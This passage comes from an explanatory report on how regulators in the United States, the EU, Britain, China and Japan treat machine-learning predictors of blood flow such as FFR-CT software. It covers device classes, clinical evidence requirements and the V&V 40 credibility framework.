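These chances apply to patients like those in NXT and would be lower in a healthier group. They also matter for any network trained to imitate such a solver, because the network would inherit the solver's error. If the network added an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the total standard deviation would rise only from 0.08 to about 0.082. A cardiologist could therefore infer almost nothing about whether this patient's 0.78 was right from the network's near-perfect agreement with the solver.

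### The six special controls

The FDA attached six special controls to the new class. Their current text is in *Coronary vascular physiologic simulation software device*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The controls date from 2015 and don't mention machine learning, but a learned predictor in this class must satisfy all six.

**Software.** The maker must verify and validate the software based on a thorough hazard analysis. It must fully characterise the technical parameters, including any proprietary algorithm that models the anatomy, and explain how the scanner's features affect the result. It must also address privacy, security and the failure of individual components. An engineer can list a CFD program's parameters, such as the size of the mesh cells. Nobody can interpret a network's weights one by one, so its maker would presumably have to describe the design and the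 training data and test a frozen version. The hazard analysis should also cover a typical failure of networks, which is to return a plausible number for a vessel unlike any in the training data.

The FDA's rule requires non-clinical bench tests showing that the computational method for measuring flow is valid. HeartFlow could compare its velocities with ones measured by laser. A predictor that returns a full flow field could go through the same test, but one that predicts FFR directly from the artery's shape has no velocities to compare. The rule doesn't specify what the maker of such a predictor should test instead.

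The **clinical data** control is the longest, with nine parts. The most important part for a learned predictor requires the maker to compare the output with "a clinically acceptable method", which for FFR means the pressure wire. Research papers often report how closely a network matches its reference solver, but that would not be enough under this control because the solver's output is itself an estimate. The maker must also show that the accuracy is clinically useful by comparing it with that of other available tests, and can use published literature to do so.

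The patients, vessel sizes and scanners in the data must represent those the product is meant for, and the maker must justify any selection. The maker must also break down results by risk factors, such as age or other illnesses, and compare them across scanners. A network can do well on average but fail on groups that were rare in its training data, so these breakdowns could be more informative for a network than for a solver.

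The statistical parts of the control require confidence intervals and the probability of a wrong result for each endpoint. The maker must not treat several vessels from one patient as independent without good reason. NXT had 484 vessels from 254 patients, and one blurred scan could affect the results for every vessel in it. The maker must also report sensitivity, specificity and agreement with the clinical method across the whole range of values, and fix any cut-off before validation begins. Fixing the cut-off matters for a network because it is easy to adjust the threshold after seeing the results until the score improves. The control does not require makers to keep training patients out of the validation set, since CFD needs no training set, but an FDA reviewer would surely ask about this.

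The maker must state which images the simulator accepts and what share it rejects, and must test repeatability with several qualified operators following the real procedure. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, but the input includes an outline of the artery that a person may have corrected, and two people will correct it differently. The rejection rate matters as much as the accuracy, because a tool can look very accurate if it rejects every difficult scan.

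Human factors tests must show that users can measure accurately with the interface, particularly where their settings affect the result. HeartFlow tested its own analysts and, separately, the customers who send in scans. If a hospital wants results within minutes, its own staff will probably do the analysts' work, and the maker would then have to test people with less practice.

The label must state the intended use, the key assumptions, the patients studied and the measurement error across the expected range. It must also include warnings about anatomy and image quality. The error table behind the 0.78 example is the kind of information required. For CFD, the key assumptions include the boundary conditions. Some of a network's assumptions are hidden in its training data, so a useful label would have to describe those data too, but the rule requires details only of the patients in the clinical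 validation.

### A neural network in the same class

The FDA applied these controls to a learned model, Keya Medical's DeepVessel FFR. The agency received the application in November 2021 and cleared it on 1 April 2022, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Keya named version 2.0 of HeartFlow's software as the predicate.

Keya's public summary describes two steps. First, networks outline the coronary arteries on the CT scan, and a trained analyst corrects the outline where necessary. Two more networks then use the outline and the image to estimate FFR at closely spaced points along the centre of each artery. One is a multi-layer perceptron, a basic type of network. The other is a bidirectional recurrent network, which processes a sequence from both ends, so its estimate at one point can account for narrowings on either side.

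These networks therefore learn a direct link from the shape and appearance of an artery to its FFR. The summary mentions no flow equation, simulated velocity or boundary conditions at any stage. HeartFlow's intended use refers to "simulated pressure, velocity and blood flow information", whereas Keya's refers to neural networks that learn to encode the arteries' characteristics. DeepVessel apparently solves no flow equation when it analyses a patient.

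Keya doesn't disclose the training data, so it's unclear whether such equations were used to train the product. If the target values came from CFD, the product is a surrogate in the usual sense and would tend to inherit the solver's bias. If they came from pressure wires, it learned directly from patient measurements. The FDA could clear the product either way because it was validated against pressure-wire measurements.

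That validation covered 244 patients and 311 vessels at four American and four European sites. Per vessel, sensitivity was 86.9 per cent and specificity 86.7 per cent. Their lower confidence limits, 80.6 and 82.0, exceeded the targets of 75 and 70, which were both stricter than HeartFlow's in NXT. The two studies don't support a ranking, though Keya's results look slightly better. The published percentages imply that 42 per cent of Keya's patients had restricted flow, against 31 per cent in NXT, and the mix of mild and severe narrowings may also have differed.

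Keya argued that the algorithms were the only difference between the products and that this raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA agreed that the products were substantially equivalent. This is an important precedent for learned predictors, because replacing the simulation with a network doesn't by itself put a product in a new class. However, the public summary has no table of errors by range, no results by scanner or age and no rejection rate, so readers can learn little from it about how the network behaves. The special controls require all of these, so the FDA presumably saw them.

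HeartFlow now describes its product as AI-based. The FDA (2025) summary of its July 2025 clearance refers to the use of deep learning since 2015, with all algorithms frozen and validated before release, but the FFR value still comes from simulated pressure, velocity and flow. Some of the clinical evidence is much older than the software. According to Innolitics, HeartFlow validated version 2.0 on sequestered NXT data, and the FDA record of a December 2018 clearance still lists DeFACTO and NXT as its trials. Reusing a locked data set saves resources, but each reuse makes the data a little less independent, particularly if developers choose between retrained networks by their scores on it.

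Hodson (2026), in *FFR-CT Software Gets FDA Clearance*, reports that the FDA cleared a newer simulator, Elucid's FFR-IQ, in October 2026. Besides the artery's shape, it uses the composition of the fatty and calcified deposits in the artery wall, on the reasoning that the deposits affect how far the vessel can widen. Elucid reports a sensitivity of 92.2 per cent and a specificity of 93.1 per cent against pressure-wire measurements.

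### Products in other classes

X1-FFR, from SpectraWAVE, estimates FFR from the X-ray images that cardiologists take during a catheter procedure, but it does not belong to the coronary simulation class. The FDA (2025) cleared it in October 2025 under the regulation for angiographic X-ray systems, with an image-analysis workstation called CAAS as the predicate. Learned algorithms trace the vessels, and conventional non-AI models calculate the FFR.

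SpectraWAVE tested X1-FFR on existing records of 306 vessels from 285 patients. The average difference from the pressure-wire measurement was 0.00, and 95 per cent of differences fell within about 0.12 either way. In NXT, HeartFlow's average error was −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.07, which puts about 95 per cent of differences between −0.17 and +0.11. The X1-FFR summary gives no sensitivity or specificity. The two products can report the same quantity to the same cardiologist under different rules, because HeartFlow's starts from a CT scan and X1-FFR starts from an X-ray.

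Implant simulators have their own device class, 21 CFR 870.1405, which the FDA created in September 2021 for HEARTguide, made by the Belgian company FEops. Some patients receive a small plug that closes off a pouch in the heart's left atrium, where clots can form. HEARTguide simulates how the plug's metal frame will deform inside a particular patient, to help the doctor choose the plug's size and position. It calculates the mechanics of metal and tissue, not blood flow.

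FEops compared its predictions with postoperative CT scans from 60 past cases at five centres. According to Innolitics' transcription of the FDA's decision summary, the predicted maximum diameter of the frame was on average 1.9 per cent too small, with limits of agreement from −11.2 to +7.4 per cent, within the goal of ±15 per cent. Three cardiologists also judged about nine in ten of the predicted shapes acceptable or better. FEops assessed its model's credibility under the engineering standard ASME V&V 40, which HeartFlow's summary does not mention.

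The FDA granted the request although it found no objective evidence that the simulation improves patients' outcomes. It reasoned that a wrong prediction would do little harm, because the doctor must still follow the plug's instructions and confirm the size and position with imaging during the procedure. It also thought it reasonable to expect the extra information to make procedures more efficient. The special controls for this class resemble the coronary ones and require a comparison with clinical data across the full range of patients, anatomies and implant sizes, as well as tests of consistency and of the users.

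FEops has since added newer plugs by citing earlier versions of its own product as predicates. According to the FDA (2025) summary of the latest clearance, from November 2025, FEops's trained analysts still run every simulation, and the doctor can neither change a result nor run another. HeartFlow and Keya also rely on analysts. A learned predictor that let surgeons try one option after another would differ from these products in who operates it as well as in speed.

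HeartFlow's Planner comes closest to that kind of use. The 2025 summary lists it under the coronary simulation rule and includes removing a narrowing from the anatomical model among the software's features. This apparently lets the doctor see what the FFR might be if a stent opened the artery. Planner was already part of the version that the FDA cleared in October 2022. The new performance data in the 2025 summary, and the plan for future changes that the FDA authorised at the same time, concern only the algorithm that measures deposits in the artery wall. The summary does not compare Planner's predictions with pressures measured after a stent went in.

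### Which of these could serve as a predicate?

To get 510(k) clearance for a learned predictor, a company must find a legally marketed device, called a predicate, with the same intended use. Any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Keya's plaque-measuring software, which the FDA (2026) cleared in June 2026, shows how much latitude companies have. It runs on a remote server and its predicate ran on a hospital desktop, but Keya successfully argued that they had the same overall intended use because both measure anatomy on a scan.

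| What the learned predictor estimates | Most likely predicate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| FFR from a coronary CT scan | DeepVessel FFR or HeartFlow | Needs a study against the pressure wire |
| FFR from coronary X-ray pictures | X1-FFR or CAAS | X1-FFR does not use AI to calculate FFR |
| FFR after removal of a coronary narrowing | HeartFlow's Planner | Little public evidence on Planner's accuracy |
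| Deformation of a heart implant | HEARTguide | Must cover every anatomy and implant size claimed |
| Pressure loss after repair of the aorta | None that clearly fits | The coronary rule does not cover the aorta |
| Risk that an aneurysm will rupture | Probably none | New purpose and no immediate way to check |

The coronary rule would not cover the surgical planner imagined earlier, because that planner models the aorta and the rule is limited to blood flow in the coronary vascular system. If the repair is a stent, the maker could try the implant class, which covers software that predicts how an implant interacts with the patient's anatomy. But HEARTguide predicts only the shape of an implant's frame, and the FDA could reasonably treat blood pressure beyond a stent as a different question. An open operation without an implant would not fit the class. A De Novo request looks likelier, and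 the maker could borrow much of its study design from NXT, replacing the pressure-wire measurements with catheter measurements taken after the repair.

A company with a rupture-risk tool might look first to software that measures the aorta. *Aortic Quantitative Analysis Software Cleared by FDA* (Hodson, 2026) describes one such product, AVIEW Aorta Metrics, which outlines the aorta on a chest CT scan and reports its diameter in each zone. The company might be able to present computed wall stress as one more measurement if its tool displays the stress and claims nothing further. But a radiologist cannot check stress on the scan the way they can check diameter, and once the company claims that the stress predicts rupture, the intended use is no longer measurement.

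The company might also point to HeartFlow's current indications, which mention "risk assessment" of coronary artery disease, but the similarity is mostly in the wording. HeartFlow describes arteries as they were on the day of the scan, and a pressure wire can confirm its FFR values within weeks. A rupture claim is a forecast about a different vessel, and no clinically acceptable measurement exists to compare it with. The reasoning that helped FEops would not apply either, because no imaging during a procedure would catch the mistake. A falsely low risk estimate could lead a surgeon to leave a dangerous aneurysm untreated, and a falsely high one could lead to an unnecessary major operation. These risks raise different questions of safety from those raised by the existing products.

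A new device without a predicate automatically falls into class III, whatever its actual risk, according to the Federal Register's *Classification of the Interventional Cardiovascular Implant Simulation Software Device* (2022). The company would then have to make a De Novo request or seek premarket approval. Even a less ambitious claim can need the De Novo route. CaRi-Heart, which measures inflammation in the coronary arteries, went through the De Novo process in July 2026, although the FDA had already cleared many other programs for coronary scans (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Grants De Novo Authorization for Coronary Inflammation Quantification Technology*). The law gives the agency 120 days to decide on a De Novo request, but HeartFlow's took nearly 13 months and FEops's took 16.

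## What do the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and Japan require?

European Union law has no counterpart to 510(k) clearance, so a company that finds a predicate in the United States has to start again in Europe. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), has applied since May 2021. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. For software, the class depends mainly on how seriously a wrong decision could harm the patient.

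The MDR counts prediction and prognosis among the purposes that make software a medical device, and it has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. The rupture calculator imagined earlier, which might not need FDA review, is therefore a regulated device in the EU. The main guide to such questions is the *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019, revised June 2025) from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of the member states. The guidance is not legally binding.

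### Rule 11 and the two uses

Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) places software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions in class IIa by default. The software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

Read literally, this would put almost any tool for the aorta in class III, since a bad enough decision about an aorta can kill. The MDCG softens the rule by combining two factors, which RAPS summarises as the significance of the information to the decision and the patient's condition:

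| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives management | Software informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The surgical planner for a narrowed aorta most likely belongs in class IIb, because the rule itself mentions surgical intervention and a wrong prediction could lead to a second operation. Its maker could use the table to argue for class IIa, since the surgeon considers the result alongside much other information. For a planner that picked the repair for a newborn with a life-threatening narrowing, a class below III would be hard to justify.

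A tool that judges rupture risk probably belongs in class III, because a falsely low result could lead to a patient's death. The maker could argue for class IIb or lower because an unruptured aneurysm is not yet a critical condition and the score only contributes to the decision, but this argument is weak because the score is calculated to prevent a death. The MDCG's example of class III software is a program that analyses images to guide treatment in acute stroke.

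The rupture alarm would probably be in class III too. Rule 11 has a separate provision for monitoring physiological processes, which goes no higher than class IIb. But according to Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations*, the MDCG reserves that provision for software meant only for monitoring. An alarm that prompts surgery also informs a treatment decision, and where two provisions apply, the stricter one decides the class.

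### The notified body and the clinical evidence

Makers of most class I devices declare their own compliance. For class IIa and above, a notified body has to agree. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU member state has designated to assess devices. It audits the maker's quality management system, which covers how the company designs, tests and corrects its product, and it examines the technical documentation. It checks the documentation of every class III device but can check samples in classes IIa and IIb. For a flow predictor, the documentation would include the hazard analysis, software tests and clinical evaluation. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the notified body audits the maker at least once a year.

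MDCG guidance of March 2020 on the clinical evaluation of software divides the evidence into three parts. The maker first shows a valid clinical association, meaning that the quantity the software reports is related to the condition. The second part is technical performance, meaning that the software computes that quantity accurately and reliably from its inputs. The third is clinical performance, meaning that the output is useful for the intended patients in the intended setting.

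A network's agreement with its reference solver belongs to the second part. For FFR, decades of work with pressure wires have settled the first part, so a maker can concentrate on the rest. The planner is also in a fairly good position, because doctors already use pressure loss to decide on treatment. The first part is hardest for rupture, because researchers still dispute how blood flow leads to rupture.

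Under the MDR, a company may use clinical data from another device if it can show that the two are equivalent, which requires similar software algorithms, among other properties. The FDA accepted the difference in algorithms between Keya's networks and HeartFlow's simulator, but that difference would count against a claim of equivalence in Europe.

The MDR also requires a clinical investigation, meaning a study in patients, for class III devices, with limited exceptions such as a modification of the maker's own marketed product. The maker of a new rupture tool would normally have to run one, while the maker of a class IIb planner might rely on existing patient records if the notified body found them sufficient.

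Under Article 5(5) of the MDR, a health institution may make and use its own device without a notified body if it does not pass the device to another legal entity, works under a suitable quality system and can explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The general safety and performance requirements still apply. This gives a university hospital that builds its own predictor a clearer legal position than the American exemption for practitioners does, though the hospital's use of the predictor becomes harder to justify once a good commercial product appears.

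### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes a second set of duties on high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU laws, including the MDR, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. In practice, this makes a learned flow predictor in class IIa or above high-risk.

The July 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for convenience or efficiency. Most flow predictors will not benefit, because one sold on its own is a product, not a component, and a network inside a larger program is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health.

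Four of the duties bear directly on a learned model:

- Data governance: the training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The maker must also record the data's origin and the assumptions about what they represent. For a network trained on simulations, those assumptions include the boundary conditions, so Yevtushenko and colleagues would have had to document that they drew the flow rate at random for 36 of their 103 patients.
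- Human oversight: the maker must design the system so that the person using it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output.
- Logging: the system must automatically record events during use, and both the maker and the hospital must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Accuracy: the maker must declare accuracy levels and the measures behind them in the instructions, and the system must cope with errors and faults.

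The only numerical requirement among these duties is the six months for logs. Makers would normally take the details from harmonised standards, and anyone who follows these technical documents is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the update.

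The amendments also make it easier to check for bias. HeartFlow's main trial included no Black patients. To find out whether its network fails in some ethnic groups, a maker would need data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects strictly. A new Article 4a allows developers to process such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must delete the protected data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

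### Dates in force and pending reform

Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but its duties for high-risk systems did not. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them were due to start. For AI in medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

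| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product laws already give equal protection |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under the MDR to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in medical devices |
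| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A maker should not need two separate assessments. The notified body that examines the product under the MDR can check the AI Act's requirements at the same time, if the authorities have confirmed that it is competent to do so.

If a company lawfully places one unit of a system on the market before August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the network, even where retraining would correct errors in patients whom the first version served badly. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining alone counts as a significant design change. Many European hospitals are public, so the 2030 deadline could still apply to some of these products if hospitals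 count as public authorities.

The larger uncertainty is the reform of the MDR itself, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would amend the MDR's classification rules. The proposal would also move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's list of product laws, as the Omnibus has already done for machinery. For products in that part, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only once lawmakers write them into the product rules. Developers preparing for August 2028 may therefore face those duties in a different form.

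Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, summarises the other changes as looser classification for certain devices, an end to the fixed five-year certificate and special routes for breakthrough products. Software that drops to class I no longer needs a notified body and so is no longer high-risk under the AI Act.

The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's text, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was expected to vote that month. National ministers reached a political agreement on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). Parliament and the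 ministers must still agree on a single text, and Rule 11 applies as it stands until they do.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which carry over the European directives that the MDR replaced. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces these regulations. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

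The older rules have no equivalent of Rule 11. They treat software as a powered device, and its class depends partly on whether it allows direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital physiological processes. If it does, it is in class IIa or higher and a UK approved body must assess it. Otherwise it can fall into class I, where the maker certifies its own product and registers it with the MHRA. A flow predictor that reports pressure in a patient's arteries is probably in class IIa, but the maker of a five-year rupture calculator could make a serious argument for class I. In the EU, the calculator would probably be in the highest class.

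This gap is smaller in practice because rules adopted in 2023 let makers sell devices with an MDR certificate in Great Britain until 30 June 2030. A company selling in both the EU and Great Britain will therefore usually seek the MDR certificate first.

In 2022 the UK government said it intended to classify software by the same two factors that the MDCG uses. The MHRA has also run a testing programme for AI devices, the AI Airlock, and in 2023 it published principles with the FDA and Health Canada for changes that a maker plans in advance. Most recently, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September 2026, made recommendations for a future framework, which do not change the law by themselves.

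### China

China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), approved Keya's learned FFR product, DeepVessel FFR, in January 2020, more than two years before the FDA cleared it. The NMPA put it in class III, the highest of its three classes.

Under China's 2021 classification guidance, software that uses an AI method not yet well established in medicine is in class III if it supports decisions and class II if it only processes or measures data. The guidance counts drawing up a treatment plan as decision support, so the surgical planner would probably be in class III, as would the rupture tool. A maker could aim for class II by presenting a computed pressure as a measurement, but this would be harder to argue if the software also compares possible operations.

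Reviewers at China's medical device regulator published *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点* (review points for decision-support software that uses deep learning) in 2019. They describe deep learning as a black-box algorithm that relies on massive data and computing power, and they focus on data quality, how well the algorithm generalises and the clinical risks of using it. The document covers software that supports decisions using data from medical devices, but makers of software that only outlines an artery may also consult it.

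The reviewers expect a maker to draw cases from varied hospitals and to keep the training, tuning and test sets entirely separate. The training set should be balanced, so that rare conditions appear often enough to learn from, while the test set should reflect the mix of patients in real practice. For a clinical trial, the maker should choose hospitals other than the main sources of the training data. This is demanding for a flow predictor, because many research teams train and test on scans from a single centre. It is also more specific than the American special controls, which do not cover training data.

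The review points also distinguish two kinds of update. An algorithm-driven update changes the method, for example the network's structure, and the maker normally has to apply for a change to its registration. A data-driven update retrains the same network on more cases and needs an application only if performance changes significantly. Otherwise, the maker handles it under its own quality system.

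### Japan

Japan has official evaluation criteria for blood-flow simulation software, *血流シミュレーションソフトウェアに関する評価指標*. A government working group drafted them and explained its reasoning in 次世代医療機器・再生医療等製品評価指標作成事業's *血流シミュレーションソフトウェア 審査ＷＧ報告書* (2018). The criteria are not binding, but a maker that skips an item must give scientific reasons.

The criteria define the product as software that builds the inner shape of a vessel or the heart from images and calculates the flow by solving equations based on physical laws, chiefly the Navier–Stokes equations. A network that predicts FFR directly from an artery's shape, as DeepVessel apparently does, solves no such equations and so falls outside the definition. A physics-informed network is a borderline case, because it is trained using the equations but does not solve them again for each patient. Makers of excluded devices may still use the parts of the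 document that apply to them.

Several parts do fit. The maker must state what image quality the software needs and what happens when a scan falls short. If a person can edit the outline of the vessel, the software must prevent edits large enough to make the calculation unsuitable. When an automatic step can no longer maintain its accuracy, the software must stop and tell the user it has stopped. With a conventional solver there is often some warning, because the calculation may fail to converge, but a network always returns an answer, so its maker would have to build the stopping rule separately.

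The criteria also distinguish accuracy from uncertainty. If a scale shows 9.8 kg for an object known to weigh 10 kg, the 0.2 kg gap is a measure of its accuracy. Uncertainty is how much the answer changes when an unknown input varies within its plausible range. The document's example is the viscosity of the patient's blood, which is usually unknown. Common values range from 0.003 to 0.006 pascal-seconds.

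For steady flow in a straight pipe, the wall shear stress is 4μQ/πr³, where μ is the viscosity, Q the flow and r the radius. With a flow of 63 cubic centimetres a second, as measured in the 73-year-old man described earlier, and a pipe 2 cm wide, the stress is 0.24 pascals at the lower viscosity and 0.48 at the upper one. A network trained at a single viscosity would output one of these values or something in between. Even if it closely matched the solver, the true stress could be up to twice as high or as little as half as large.

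Makers are expected to test such effects together, because they interact and separate tests may not reveal the final error. For boundary conditions, this means varying the inlet flow and its profile within the range found in living people.

A clinical trial is necessary only when laboratory tests, animal studies and published work cannot show that the product is effective and safe. In principle, a trial is required if the product's purpose or performance clearly differs from that of existing devices. For software that reports an established quantity and adds no new function, a numerical comparison with an approved product may be enough. This could apply to a new CT-derived FFR program but not to a rupture predictor.

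In Japan, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency reviews applications for the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW), which grants approval. HeartFlow applied in February 2015, and 19 months later an expert committee endorsed its product as a "controlled" device, the second-lowest of Japan's four classes, according to MHLW's *審議結果報告書* (2016). One condition of approval limits how the company may use the CT data that hospitals send it, but it may use the data to improve the product and develop the next generation.

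The second case is a CT-derived FFR program that the ministry approved in March 2026, about nine months after the application. According to PMDA's review summary, *審査概要* (2026), the clinical evidence was a performance test on existing patient records from China. The reviewers did not consult outside experts. The summary omits the number of patients and the accuracy, and it does not discuss whether the results apply to Japanese patients. The FDA was more openly cautious about applying HeartFlow's foreign data to US patients.

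The Japanese criteria advise makers to consult the PMDA on whether a later change needs a new application, rather than deciding alone. Japan's IDATEN scheme also lets a maker have a plan for future changes confirmed in advance, much like the American change control plans. The 2026 FFR program did not use the scheme.

In the EU, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. Under the AI Act, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification. The table lists these rules alongside the classes and evidence requirements that would probably apply to the two uses.

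| | Risk class | Who reviews | Clinical evidence expected | Later changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Planner probably IIb, rupture tool probably III | Notified body | Clinical evaluation, normally with a new study in class III | Notified body approves those affecting safety or performance |
| Great Britain | Probably IIa, with class I arguable for a rupture calculator | Approved body, or the maker alone in class I | Clinical evaluation | Approved body reviews substantial changes above class I |
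| China | Probably III for both | NMPA | Depends on risk, with any trial at hospitals outside the main training sources | New application if the method or performance changes significantly |
| Japan | II for CT-derived FFR, no clear precedent for the two uses | PMDA, then the health ministry | Existing records can suffice for FFR, trial in principle for a new purpose | Consult the PMDA, or agree a plan in advance under IDATEN |

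## How is a simulation shown to be credible, and do the methods fit a learned model?

The regulators described so far all want evidence that a model's output can be trusted, but few specify how much. Device engineers often decide how much they need using V&V 40, a verification and validation standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. FEops used it for HEARTguide. The FDA recognises the standard and extended it in its own guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

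V&V 40 ties the amount of evidence to the harm that a wrong answer could do, but it sets no pass mark. According to its scope statement, reprinted by GlobalSpec, engineers have to use their judgement, and V&V 40 is neither a step-by-step guide nor a quantitative method. The FDA's version has nine steps, which FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained in the agency's webinar on the guidance (2024).

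### One predictor, two uses

A learned flow predictor might take a CT scan of a narrowed aorta and a flow rate, and return the pressure loss across the narrowing. One hospital might add the result to its report but still have a cardiologist measure the loss with a catheter before anyone decides on a repair. Another might stop measuring with a catheter and operate whenever the predicted loss is above 10 mmHg.

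The first step is to state the question of interest, which should be about the real world, not the model. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. A suitable question for both hospitals is whether this patient's narrowing causes enough pressure loss to justify a repair.

The second step is to state the context of use, which is the model's role in answering that question. The maker describes the type of model, its main inputs and their sources, and the other information the doctor will have. The two hospitals differ here because only one has a catheter measurement.

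The third step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the model's results lead to a wrong decision that harms someone. It has two components. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence. Pathmanathan rated influence toward the low end when a clinician should also use other sources, and high when the output alone determines the therapy. Decision consequence is what happens to the patient if the decision is wrong. The FDA wants makers to consider both how severe and how likely the harm is.

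When a webinar listener asked whether this step judges the model's robustness, Pathmanathan answered that decision consequence has nothing to do with the model. High accuracy therefore does not lower the consequence. The consequence is also equally serious in both hospitals, since a wrong decision means either a needless operation or an untreated narrowing. Describing the output as supplementary lowers the model's influence but not the decision consequence.

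Webinar participants discussed a five-level scale of model risk. If influence and consequence count equally, a model with low influence and a serious consequence falls in the middle of the scale, and one with high influence and the same consequence falls at the top. The middle rating holds only while cardiologists keep taking catheter measurements. If they start skipping the catheter whenever the predicted figure looks reassuring, that figure decides the case instead of supplementing the measurement, even though the label hasn't changed.

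### From risk to evidence

The fourth and fifth steps are to choose the evidence and decide how rigorous each part should be. Four kinds of check matter most.

Code verification checks a program for bugs. The engineer runs the program on a problem with an exact solution, such as steady flow in a straight pipe, and compares the output with that solution.

Calculation verification estimates the numerical error in a case that has no exact solution, such as a real aorta. The usual method is mesh refinement. For example, a solver might give a pressure loss of 24 mmHg on a coarse mesh, 21 mmHg with cells half as wide and 20.25 mmHg with cells a quarter as wide. The change falls from 3 to 0.75 mmHg, the factor of four expected for many common solvers. The results are therefore converging on 20 mmHg, and the finest mesh gives an error of about 0.25 mmHg. Each halving of the cell width multiplies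 the number of cells by eight, so the check takes a lot of computation.

Validation compares the model's predictions with real-world measurements that were not used to build it. Applicability is how relevant those measurements are to the context of use. For example, matching catheter readings in adults may not show that a solver is accurate in newborns.

V&V 40 divides these checks into 13 credibility factors, which *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists. Each factor has increasing levels of rigour, and the maker picks one that suits the model risk. For the number of test samples in a validation experiment, the levels are a single sample, several samples, and enough samples for a statistical conclusion.

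The FDA added to V&V 40 because the standard implicitly assumes validation on a laboratory bench. That works for a metal implant, but validating software that simulates a patient often makes sense only against clinical or animal data. The agency therefore recognises eight categories of evidence, which *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) lists as code verification, calibration, bench tests, tests in living subjects, comparison with populations, emergent behaviour, plausibility, and numerical error and uncertainty under the conditions of use. The agency recommends that a submission contain some evidence on each of three things: bugs, numerical error and whether the model reproduces reality.

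For the aortic predictor, the maker's plan might look like this. The entries are illustrations, because the FDA sets no numbers.

| Check | Extra figure in a report | Deciding input |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases with known answers | A handful | Many, across the full range of flow rates and vessel widths |
| Numerical error | Estimated on a few typical aortas | Estimated across all shapes on the label and small compared with 10 mmHg |
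| Comparison with catheter readings | About 20 patients at one hospital | About 200 patients at several hospitals, with the cut-off fixed in advance |
| Flow rate | The maker documents its source | The maker measures how errors in it change the result |
| Applicability | A written argument that the patients are similar | Separate results for each group, with untested groups excluded |

Testing the predictor on 200 patients instead of 20 gives a much more precise estimate of its success rate. If it puts 18 of 20 patients on the correct side of the cut-off, its success rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. With 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85 to 93 per cent. The 20-patient result is tolerable if the prediction will be checked with a catheter, but it would be a poor basis for surgery.

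In the sixth step the maker explains why the planned evidence should be enough, and the FDA encourages it to submit the plan for comment at that point. In the seventh the maker carries out the plan, in the eighth it uses the results to reassess whether the evidence is adequate, and in the ninth it writes a report on the model's credibility.

The eighth step includes comparing the predictions with the decision threshold, here 10 mmHg. If the predictor has no bias and a typical error (one standard deviation) of 4 mmHg, a predicted loss of 25 mmHg is safely above the threshold, but a predicted loss of 12 mmHg leaves a 31 per cent chance that the true value is 10 or less. The first hospital would discover this with the catheter, but in the second, nearly a third of the patients with that reading would have an operation that the hospital's own rule does not support.

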